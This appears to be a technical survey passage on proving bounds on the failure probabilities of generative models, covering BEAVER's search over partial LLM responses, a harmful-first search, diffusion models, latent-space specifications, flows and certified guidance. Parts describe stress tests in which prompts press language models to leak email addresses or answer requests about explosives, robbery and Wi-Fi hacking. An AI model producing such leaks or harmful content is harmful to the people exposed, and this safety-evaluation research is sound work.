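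However, the sampler needs only one uniform random number per token. It can divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals whose lengths are the token probabilities pᵢ, then pick the token whose interval contains the number. The latent space then has 32 dimensions, and each partial response corresponds to a box whose volume is the product of its token probabilities. Every point in a completed response's box produces that same response, so a verifier can classify the box without bound propagation.

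### The tree of partial responses

In *BEAVER*, Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) search the tree of partial responses by branch and bound, much as PV splits a continuous latent space. They bound the probability that a response has the required property. Subtracting their bounds from 1 gives bounds on the failure probability.

BEAVER starts with the empty response, which has probability 1. In each round it takes the most probable unresolved partial response and runs the model on it once. The result is a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these by the probability of the partial response gives the probability of each extension. An oracle, which is a separate program that checks the property, then accepts or rejects whatever it can already judge. At any moment,

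lower bound on failure = total probability of the rejected responses;

upper bound on failure = the same total + the probability of everything unresolved.

The following example uses invented probabilities. Every response has two tokens, each of them a, b or c, and a response fails if it contains c.

| Forward pass | Extensions and their probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
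| none | | 0 | 1 |
| 1, on the empty response | a 0.7, b 0.2, c 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2, on a | aa 0.42, ab 0.21, ac 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 3, on b | ba 0.10, bb 0.02, bc 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Like PV, BEAVER can stop after any pass and still return valid bounds. After the second pass, only b is unresolved. BEAVER counts every continuation of b as safe in the lower bound and as a failure in the upper bound, so the true failure probability lies between them. Each possible response has either been judged or begins with exactly one unresolved partial response, so all the probability is counted exactly once. For the same reason, BEAVER can discard very unlikely tokens to save memory, provided that it adds their probability to the upper bound.

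In the example, the oracle rejects c after one token because no continuation can remove it. The first version of BEAVER, from December 2025, required that no continuation could undo a violation of any property. A date format doesn't meet this requirement, because "2024" is not a full date but can become one, so the user had to check instead whether the text could still be completed into a date. A later revision accepts any deterministic test and runs it only on completed responses unless early rejection is safe. The oracles in the experiments include a solver that checks whether two formulas are equal, a search for leaked email addresses, a detector of insecure code and a neural network that scores toxic language. For toxic language, the bounds apply to the network's classifications, including its mistakes.

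Suresh and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable partial response first brings every unresolved partial response below a chosen probability, the tolerance, in the fewest possible forward passes. The result does not cover the gap between the bounds, which is the sum of all the unresolved probabilities and can be much larger than the tolerance. In their toy example, a tolerance of 0.08 leaves a gap of 0.33.

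### Bounds for formulas, addresses and code

The first version's main test gave models 100 math word problems with letters in place of numbers. Each answer was a formula of up to 32 tokens. The verifier could use at most 100 forward passes per problem. The baseline sampled whole responses and added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so its bounds were also deterministic. The table shows the average bounds on the probability of a correct answer.

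| Model | Sampled responses | BEAVER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 to 0.433 | 0.343 to 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.356 to 0.704 | 0.395 to 0.439 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.384 to 0.541 | 0.404 to 0.426 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.430 to 0.552 | 0.435 to 0.454 |

Suresh and colleagues rank the models by their lower bounds, but the proof supports only part of that ranking. The intervals show that Qwen3-4B is the weakest and that Llama-3.3-70B beats Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen2.5-14B could be second, third or, by a very small margin, first.

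BEAVER's bounds are also much tighter here than a confidence interval would be with the same number of forward passes. Correct formulas average 12 tokens, so 100 passes produce about eight responses. Even if all eight give the same result, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.37 wide.

The revised paper tests 300 prompts per task on five models. In the privacy task, the prompt contains text pressing the model to disclose data, five names with their email addresses, and a sixth name. The response fails if it contains a known address from the leaked Enron emails. For all five models, the average probability of failure was about one half. BEAVER needed 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt, and its average gap was at most 0.043. The sampling baseline needed 236 to 264 passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

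Code and ordinary sentences have many more plausible continuations. For Qwen3-4B completing C and C++ programs, with responses of at most 32 tokens, the gap closed slowly:

| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Average gap | Undecided prompts, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |

A prompt is undecided if the bounds do not show whether its failure probability exceeds 0.1. At the finest tolerance, the number of forward passes BEAVER uses would be enough to sample about 190 full responses. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from that many samples is at most about 0.15 wide and usually much narrower, so on this task BEAVER's bounds are certain but no tighter than those from sampling.

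A proof from one run holds only for the probabilities that the server returned during that run. When Suresh and colleagues repeated identical runs, 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts changed category because the server returned slightly different probabilities.

### Searching for harmful responses first

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) explore the same tree but look for failures first. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model. The difference between the average internal activations of the two groups gives a "harmful direction". A partial response scores highly if it is probable and its activations point in that direction. The program extends the highest-scoring partial response with each of its K most probable next tokens, and adds the probability of every harmful response it finds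 to the lower bound.

This lower bound is deterministic. The harmful direction affects only the order of the search, so a useless direction makes the bound smaller but still valid. The method assumes that a harmful response stays harmful whatever text follows it, and it must count each response only once. The pseudocode for the second half of the search never removes a counted response, so a literal implementation could add the same probability twice.

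The upper bound comes from ordinary sampling and holds with 95% confidence. In the experiments, each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total, with responses of up to 128 tokens. The oracles below were lists of forbidden words.

| Model and request | Temperature | K | Proved lower bound | Sampling interval (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive | 1.0 | 20 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 to 0.284 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive | 0.8 | 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 0.049 |
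| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 1.0 | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.024 to 0.207 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi hacking | 1.0 | 20 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.027 to 0.235 |

In the last two rows, sampling gives a lower limit millions of times higher than the proved bound. In the first two, sampling found no failures, while the proved bound at least shows that failure is possible. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot be certified as safe, but that follows only if the user accepts no chance of failure. A lower bound of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ does not rule out a failure probability below one in a million. The largest bound they list is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

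Suresh and colleagues reimplemented this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, giving it the number of forward passes that BEAVER had used. Converted to failure probabilities, the average bounds were:

| Task and model | BEAVER | Sampled responses | Harmful-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 0.306 to 0.524 | 0.137 to 0.634 | 0.163 to 1 |
| Code, Gemma-3-12B | 0.293 to 0.517 | 0.113 to 0.642 | 0.192 to 1 |
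| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 0.083 to 0.362 | 0.008 to 0.417 | 0.066 to 1 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 0.701 to 0.961 | 0.042 to 0.972 | 0.342 to 1 |

The harmful-first search gave a tighter lower bound than the sampling baseline in every row, and BEAVER's was tighter still. Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for rare failures, but failures were common on these prompts. The comparison also depends on a rival team's implementation.

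### Diffusion models

For a diffusion model, z contains the starting noise and the noise added at each step. A model that works on 16,384 numbers and adds noise 50 times after the start has 835,584 latent coordinates. Some samplers add no noise after the start, and flow-matching models usually don't either, so their z has only 16,384 coordinates.

*ProTIP* (2024) verifies text-to-image diffusion models statistically. It perturbs a prompt at random and estimates how often the result is an adversarial example, an input that makes the model go wrong. It uses hypothesis tests with early stopping to identify the adversarial examples, and concentration inequalities to determine how many perturbations to test. Because *ProTIP* treats the model as a black box, it does not need to analyse the denoising steps. Its guarantee holds with a stated confidence and covers random variations of a prompt, so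 it does not bound the failure probability of the worst variation.

No one seems to have published a deterministic bound on the failure probability of a diffusion model in 2025 or 2026, and the same is probably true of flow-matching models, though this is less certain. BEAVER's approach does not apply because the noise is continuous, so there is no finite list of next values with known probabilities. The noise can be truncated to a box of about ±5.7 in each of the 835,584 coordinates, which contains 99% of draws. The main obstacle is that bound propagation would have to pass that box through the denoising network 50 times, and the bounds would loosen at every step.

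### Other prompts and longer responses

Each language-model bound applies to one prompt and one decoding rule. When Suresh and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B from ordinary sampling to always choosing the most probable token, the number of code prompts with a failure probability proved to be above 0.1 fell from 103 to 85. The number with a failure probability proved to be at most 0.1 rose from 53 to 215.

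For a short list of prompts, a user can run BEAVER on each one, and the largest upper bound holds for every prompt on the list. The bounds are deterministic, so they need no correction for the number of prompts. This approach isn't feasible for all prompts of 20 tokens, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰³ of them.

Suresh and colleagues instead draw 300 prompts at random from a population they built. For Llama-3.3-70B on code, BEAVER proved a failure probability above 0.1 for 155 of them. With 95% confidence, it would prove the same for 45.9% to 57.4% of the population. The true share above 0.1 could be higher, since BEAVER left some prompts undecided, and the result gives no upper bound on the failure probability of the worst prompt.

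Long responses are harder to certify. The upper bound on failure falls only when BEAVER completes a response and the oracle accepts it, so certifying a failure probability of at most 0.01 requires completed safe responses that together have at least 99% of the probability. If a model had two equally likely tokens at each of 32 steps, there would be 4.3 billion possible responses, and BEAVER would have to complete nearly all of them. Proving that a model is risky can take much less computation, because when the oracle rejects a response early, every continuation also counts as a failure.

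Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before a short answer. Suresh and colleagues sample a chain, hold it fixed and verify only the answer. They drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the failure probability for nine of the ten code prompts was provably above 0.1 under some chains and provably at most 0.1 under others. A bound for one chain therefore does not apply to the prompt as a whole.

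Averaging over chains restores a bound for the prompt, but only at a chosen confidence level. By Hoeffding's inequality, the prompt's failure probability is at most the average of the 50 upper bounds plus 0.17, with 95% confidence. Fifty complete runs without a failure would give a limit of 0.06 at the same confidence, without verifying the answers.

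## What a guarantee over latent space says about real data

A generator can also supply the test inputs for a second network. If d is a decoder that makes faces and N is a classifier, then N(d(z)) is one larger network with a random input, and any method that bounds a failure probability over z applies to it. ApproxLine's tests on faces had this form, with z restricted to a path between two latent codes. A certificate for N(d(z)) covers images that the decoder makes, but users mostly care about photographs and need to know what the certificate implies for those.

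### A generator as the specification

No formula in pixels describes "the same face, turned by 30 degrees", although limits on pixel values can describe noise. In *Neurosymbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out that anyone who could define all stop signs in pixels could use the definition as a detector and would not need machine learning. They therefore allow a specification to contain trained networks.

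With a decoder in that role, the test inputs are the images d(z) for all z in some latent set Z. A worst-case proof shows that N answers correctly for all of them. If Z has probability q, N then fails with probability at most 1 − q.

*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021), an early worst-case method, propagates interval bounds through the network for small changes to chosen latent coordinates. It first assumes that the decoder exactly inverts the encoder. Decoding a real image's code then returns that same image, so a proof that covers the code also covers the image. Ordinary decoders, however, only approximate the image.

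### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

A realistic decoder is usually a large network, and the verifier has to propagate Z through all of it before reaching the classifier. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids this by splitting the classifier in two. The early layers turn an image into a list of features, and the remaining layers, the task head, turn the features into an answer. Hanspal and Lomuscio attach an invertible encoding head, often a single layer, that maps the features to a latent code of the same length. They train this head together with a decoder as a variational autoencoder.

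To verify a latent set, the verifier runs the encoding head backwards to get the corresponding features, then runs the task head forwards. The decoder only helps with training and displays counterexamples.

One test used a gender classifier with 6,000 ReLUs and CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels. For each of 100 faces, the verifier had to prove that the predicted gender stays the same along the latent segment between the face and a flipped version of it.

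| Set-up | Activations in the proof | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder in front | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Deeper decoder in front | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-18 decoder in front | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| Inverted head, 32 dimensions | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Inverted head, 392 dimensions | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

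The ResNet-18 decoder made the most realistic images of the three decoders, but no proofs succeeded with it. With the inverted head, the decoder's realism does not affect how much computation a proof needs. The method also worked for a classifier with 72,000 ReLUs and for a ResNet-18 that recognises traffic signs, with 96 proofs out of 100 in about two seconds each. The table is better evidence about speed than about robustness, because each set-up has its own latent space, so its proofs cover a different set of images.

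The worst-case guarantee holds for any image whose code lies in Z, whether the image came from a camera or a decoder. A user can encode a new photograph and check whether the proof covers it, but the photograph's code will almost never lie exactly on a segment. Hanspal and Lomuscio found that the codes of intermediate poses mostly lie close to the segment, though the proof does not cover nearby codes. When they tried to verify boxes around a code in the 32-dimensional spaces, the largest half-width they could prove was 0.01, and fewer than 10% of the queries succeeded.

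The proof also shows only that the classifier's answer is constant. The classifier's early layers define the latent space, so if they map two different faces to the same code, both faces get the same answer, and the proof succeeds even if that answer is wrong for one of them.

### One latent direction for one feature

A straight path between two latent codes can change more than the user intended. Yuan and colleagues point out that a path between two head positions may also change the person's apparent gender, and that a path from an image to a copy rotated by 30 degrees may pass through one rotated by 90. Their framework, GCERT, retrains the generator so that each kind of change corresponds to one latent direction and happens gradually.

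To find the directions, GCERT computes the Jacobian matrix J, which records how each pixel responds to a small change in each latent coordinate. It splits JᵀJ into a simple low-rank part and noise, and takes perpendicular directions from the low-rank part. A generator of faces with 256 by 256 pixels had about 35 such directions. To make changes gradual, retraining adds the penalty

‖ηG(z₁) + (1 − η)G(z₀) − G(z)‖,

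where z lies a fraction η of the way from z₀ to z₁. The published formula has a minus sign before the second term, which must be a misprint, because the penalty would then not vanish even at z = z₀. The penalty pulls each intermediate image towards a cross-fade of the two end images. Only the original training loss, which GCERT keeps, favours a realistic face over two half-transparent ones.

Each change is a segment in latent space, which existing verifiers can propagate through the generator and the classifier. For piecewise-linear networks of fixed depth, exact verification takes time polynomial in the layer width for a segment, but exponential time for a general region. The verifier can give a worst-case guarantee for the whole segment or, like ApproxLine, compute the fraction of the segment on which the classifier is correct. The generators made digits and small photographs of 32 by 32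 pixels, faces of 64 by 64 and driving scenes of 256 by 128. Faces of 256 by 256 were too large for current verifiers. For geometric changes such as rotation, GCERT's description of the possible images was about 60% tighter than the best earlier one.

Yuan and colleagues call the certification sound and complete. This is true of the images the generator makes from the segment, but they also claim that the segment contains every image with the intended change and no others. Their proof assumes that retraining has made the generator continuous and its directions independent, which a training penalty encourages but cannot guarantee. They also argue that if the segment missed an image, two different codes would have to produce the same image, but it could simply be that no code produces the missing image. Their 10,000 random checks of rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing found no violation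 of continuity, but testing samples cannot rule one out.

### Sets of typical inputs

A flow is a generator with as many latent coordinates as outputs and an exact inverse. Every image x therefore has exactly one code, F⁻¹(x), and the flow also gives the density of x:

p(x) = |det ∂F⁻¹/∂x| × p_latent(F⁻¹(x)).

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) builds flows whose Jacobian determinant is constant. The density of an image is then a fixed multiple of the density of its code, so the flow maps the most typical codes to exactly the most typical images.

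The main building block splits the coordinates into two groups, leaves the first unchanged and adds a function of the first to the second:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁).

This layer has Jacobian determinant 1 for any m, and subtracting m(x₁) inverts it. If m is a ReLU network, the layer is piecewise linear, so exact verifiers can handle it.

VeriFlow also replaces the Gaussian latent distribution with a Laplace distribution, because these verifiers need flat boundaries and the most typical Gaussian codes form a ball. The Laplace density depends only on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. In two dimensions, the most typical 95% of codes are therefore those with |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 4.74, which form a diamond.

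The verifier proves the property for every code in such a set, so the guarantee is worst-case within the set. The sets covered in published experiments have far too little probability to give a useful bound on failures. The 2024 tests used 10-by-10-pixel images of digits and covered only part of the most typical 1% of codes, so the implied upper bound on the failure probability is above 0.99. In the 2026 conference version, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner trained a flow on 28-by-28-pixel images of the digit zero and proved in 3.7 seconds that a small classifier is robust to changes of 0.001 per pixel. But a problem with the verification tool confined that proof to a small box containing less than 1% of the intended set.

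They also tested how well the flow matched real digits. The latent codes of real zeros had nearly the right distribution of sizes but not of directions, and only about half of the 784 coordinates passed a symmetry test. They conclude that the typical set contains the typical real digits and probably also some images unlike any digit. A proof for such a set is harder than necessary but still covers the real digits.

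### Sampling only from proved boxes

Certified guidance changes the generator instead of testing a second network. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025) applies it to generators that propose routes for a vehicle or drone, with rules such as "never touch a wall". The algorithm uses gradient ascent to find a latent point whose route satisfies the rule with some margin. It then grows a box around that point while CROWN can still prove that every route from the box obeys the rule. After repeating this from several starting points, it samples the latent Gaussian only within the verified boxes.

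The guarantee covers every latent point in the boxes, so the modified generator obeys the rule with probability 1 for one fixed starting position. In four tasks, 8%, 27%, 11% and 47% of the original GAN's routes obeyed the rule. Some of these GANs had trained only on routes without violations, so the generator introduced the collisions. Ordinary guidance, which searches for a good latent point for every sample, achieved between 72% and 100% compliance, and certified guidance achieved 100% in all four tasks.

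Each verification step took about 2 minutes for a GAN and about 2 hours for a diffusion model, even though the diffusion models used only six denoising steps and added no noise after the start. The three-dimensional drone task was too large for the diffusion version.

In principle, the original generator's failure probability is also at most 1 minus the total probability of the boxes, but this bound is probably close to 1. The GAN for the maze has about 24 latent coordinates, and a box of half-width 0.1 in 24 dimensions contains less than 10⁻²⁶ of the Gaussian's probability. The modified generator may therefore have lost most of the original's variety. Giacomarra and colleagues report that its samples have about the same likelihood as rule-abiding samples from the original, but likelihood does not measure variety, since one likely route repeated 200 times would also score well.

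In these tasks, a program can give the same guarantee more simply by checking each finished route against the rule and discarding the bad ones, which keeps the full variety of good routes. In the paper's timings, the original GAN took about 3 seconds to produce 200 good routes this way, compared with half a second for the certified GAN. Certified guidance is more useful when good routes are extremely rare or when the system has no time to sample again.

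### From generated data to real data

When generated images are used in place of photographs, the bound must include the difference between the two distributions. The inequalities below follow from standard definitions, not from any of these four works.

The total variation distance τ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Failure is an event, so if N fails on generated data with probability at most ε,

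P_real(failure) ≤ ε + τ.

The data here include the correct labels, so τ also counts images that the generator labels wrongly. As an example, suppose the small network's output, ReLU(0.5 + z), is the generated data and failure means a value of at least 2, which has probability 0.0668. If the real data follow ReLU(0.6 + z), then τ is 0.040 and the bound on the real failure probability is 0.107, while the actual probability is 0.081.

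This inequality is useless for most decoders. Consider a ReLU decoder with 32 latent coordinates and 12,288 output values, enough for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Its outputs lie on a finite number of flat pieces, each with at most 32 dimensions, which together have zero volume in the output space. If the real data have a density, they land on these pieces with probability 0, while the generated data always do. Then τ = 1, and the bound is vacuous however good the images look. Adding noise to every output value gives the generated data a density, but the verifier then has to handle 12,288 more random coordinates. Flows avoid the problem because they have as many latent coordinates as outputs, so τ can be below 1. However, statistical tests like those for VeriFlow can only reveal a difference and cannot put an upper limit on τ.

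The Wasserstein distance W works better when the generated images are close to real ones without matching them exactly. It is the smallest average distance by which one must move the generated data to turn them into the real data. Suppose the classifier's margin, which is negative when it fails, changes by at most L times the distance between two images. Then for any t above 0,

P_real(margin below 0) ≤ P_gen(margin below Lt) + W/t.

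To prove this, we pair each real image with a generated one so that the average distance between them is W. If a real image has a negative margin, either the generated image is at least t away or its margin is below Lt. The first case has probability at most W/t by Markov's inequality.

In the small example, L = 1 and W = 0.071. The best t is about 0.55, which gives 0.171 + 0.129 = 0.300. This is much looser than 0.107, but the inequality still gives a bound when τ = 1.

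Both L and W are hard to certify. Proved values of L for deep networks are often very large. To bring W/t down to 0.01, t must be 100 times W, so nearly all generated images need a margin of at least 100LW. As for W, nobody has the real distribution, only samples from it, and estimates from samples converge very slowly in high dimensions. A Wasserstein GAN does train a second network, the critic, to estimate W through the formula

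W = sup over f of (E_real[f] − E_gen[f]),

where f ranges over functions with Lipschitz constant 1. As Giacomarra and colleagues note, the usual training penalty does not guarantee that the critic satisfies this condition. Even a critic that does satisfy it gives only a lower bound on W, because W is the largest value over all such functions, and the inequality needs an upper bound.

An exact inverse removes the need for either distance. If a proof covers every code in Z, and each real image has a code from which the flow reproduces it exactly, then

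P_real(failure) ≤ P_real(code outside Z).

The right side can be estimated from unlabelled photographs, provided the proved property does not depend on their labels. If 50 of 1,000 fresh images have codes outside Z, the right side is at most about 0.063 with 95% confidence. Abu Zaid and colleagues use real data similarly, adjusting the size of the typical set until it contains the desired share of a calibration set. The same inequality holds for the encoding head of Hanspal and Lomuscio, although almost every new code would lie outside their thin sets.

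To check plain accuracy, a user can run the classifier on fresh labelled photographs and bound its real failure probability from the number of mistakes, without any proof over latent space. Such a proof is more useful for properties whose failure a single run cannot reveal, such as robustness to every small change of an image. The user would otherwise need a separate robustness proof for each photograph.

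### Which network is at fault

A certificate over latent space applies to real data only as far as the generator models that data accurately. Hanspal and Lomuscio accept that nobody can guarantee that a latent set contains every variation the user has in mind, but they recommend such sets for changes that are hard to define mathematically. For those changes, the alternative is usually to test a finite number of images.

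One reply is that a person can tell from a counterexample which of the two networks is at fault. When a proof fails, the verifier can return a latent code, and a person can inspect the image decoded from it. The classifier is at fault if the image is a clear 7 that it handles badly, and the generator is at fault if the image is a smear. In the 2024 tests of VeriFlow, Abu Zaid and colleagues used a verifier to search for digits that a classifier recognises with low confidence. The verifier returned noise without the flow, but images that resembled a 7 and an 8 with it.

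The diagnosis takes more work if the proof leaves out the decoder. Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded their counterexamples and ran the complete classifier on the resulting images. The classifier still failed on only 34% of the face images, compared with 85% of the traffic sign images. A short local search starting from the remaining counterexamples raised these shares to 100% and 92%.

This reply covers only the failures that a verifier finds. A successful proof produces no counterexample, so it cannot reveal that the generator left something out. If a decoder ignores head position, it produces the same frontal face for every code, and any classifier that recognises that face passes the test for turned heads. Yuan and colleagues discuss a generator trained only on images of closed eyes, which cannot be used to certify a face recogniser against open ones. They consider such gaps outside the scope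 of certification and suggest retraining the generator on the missing kind of image, which helps only if the user already suspects the gap.

Smeared images that confuse the classifier make the failure bound too high, which is safe, but real images the generator can't produce can make it too low. Counterexamples reveal only the smeared images. To find the missing ones, the user has to start from real data, for example by encoding new photographs and checking whether the decoder can reproduce them.
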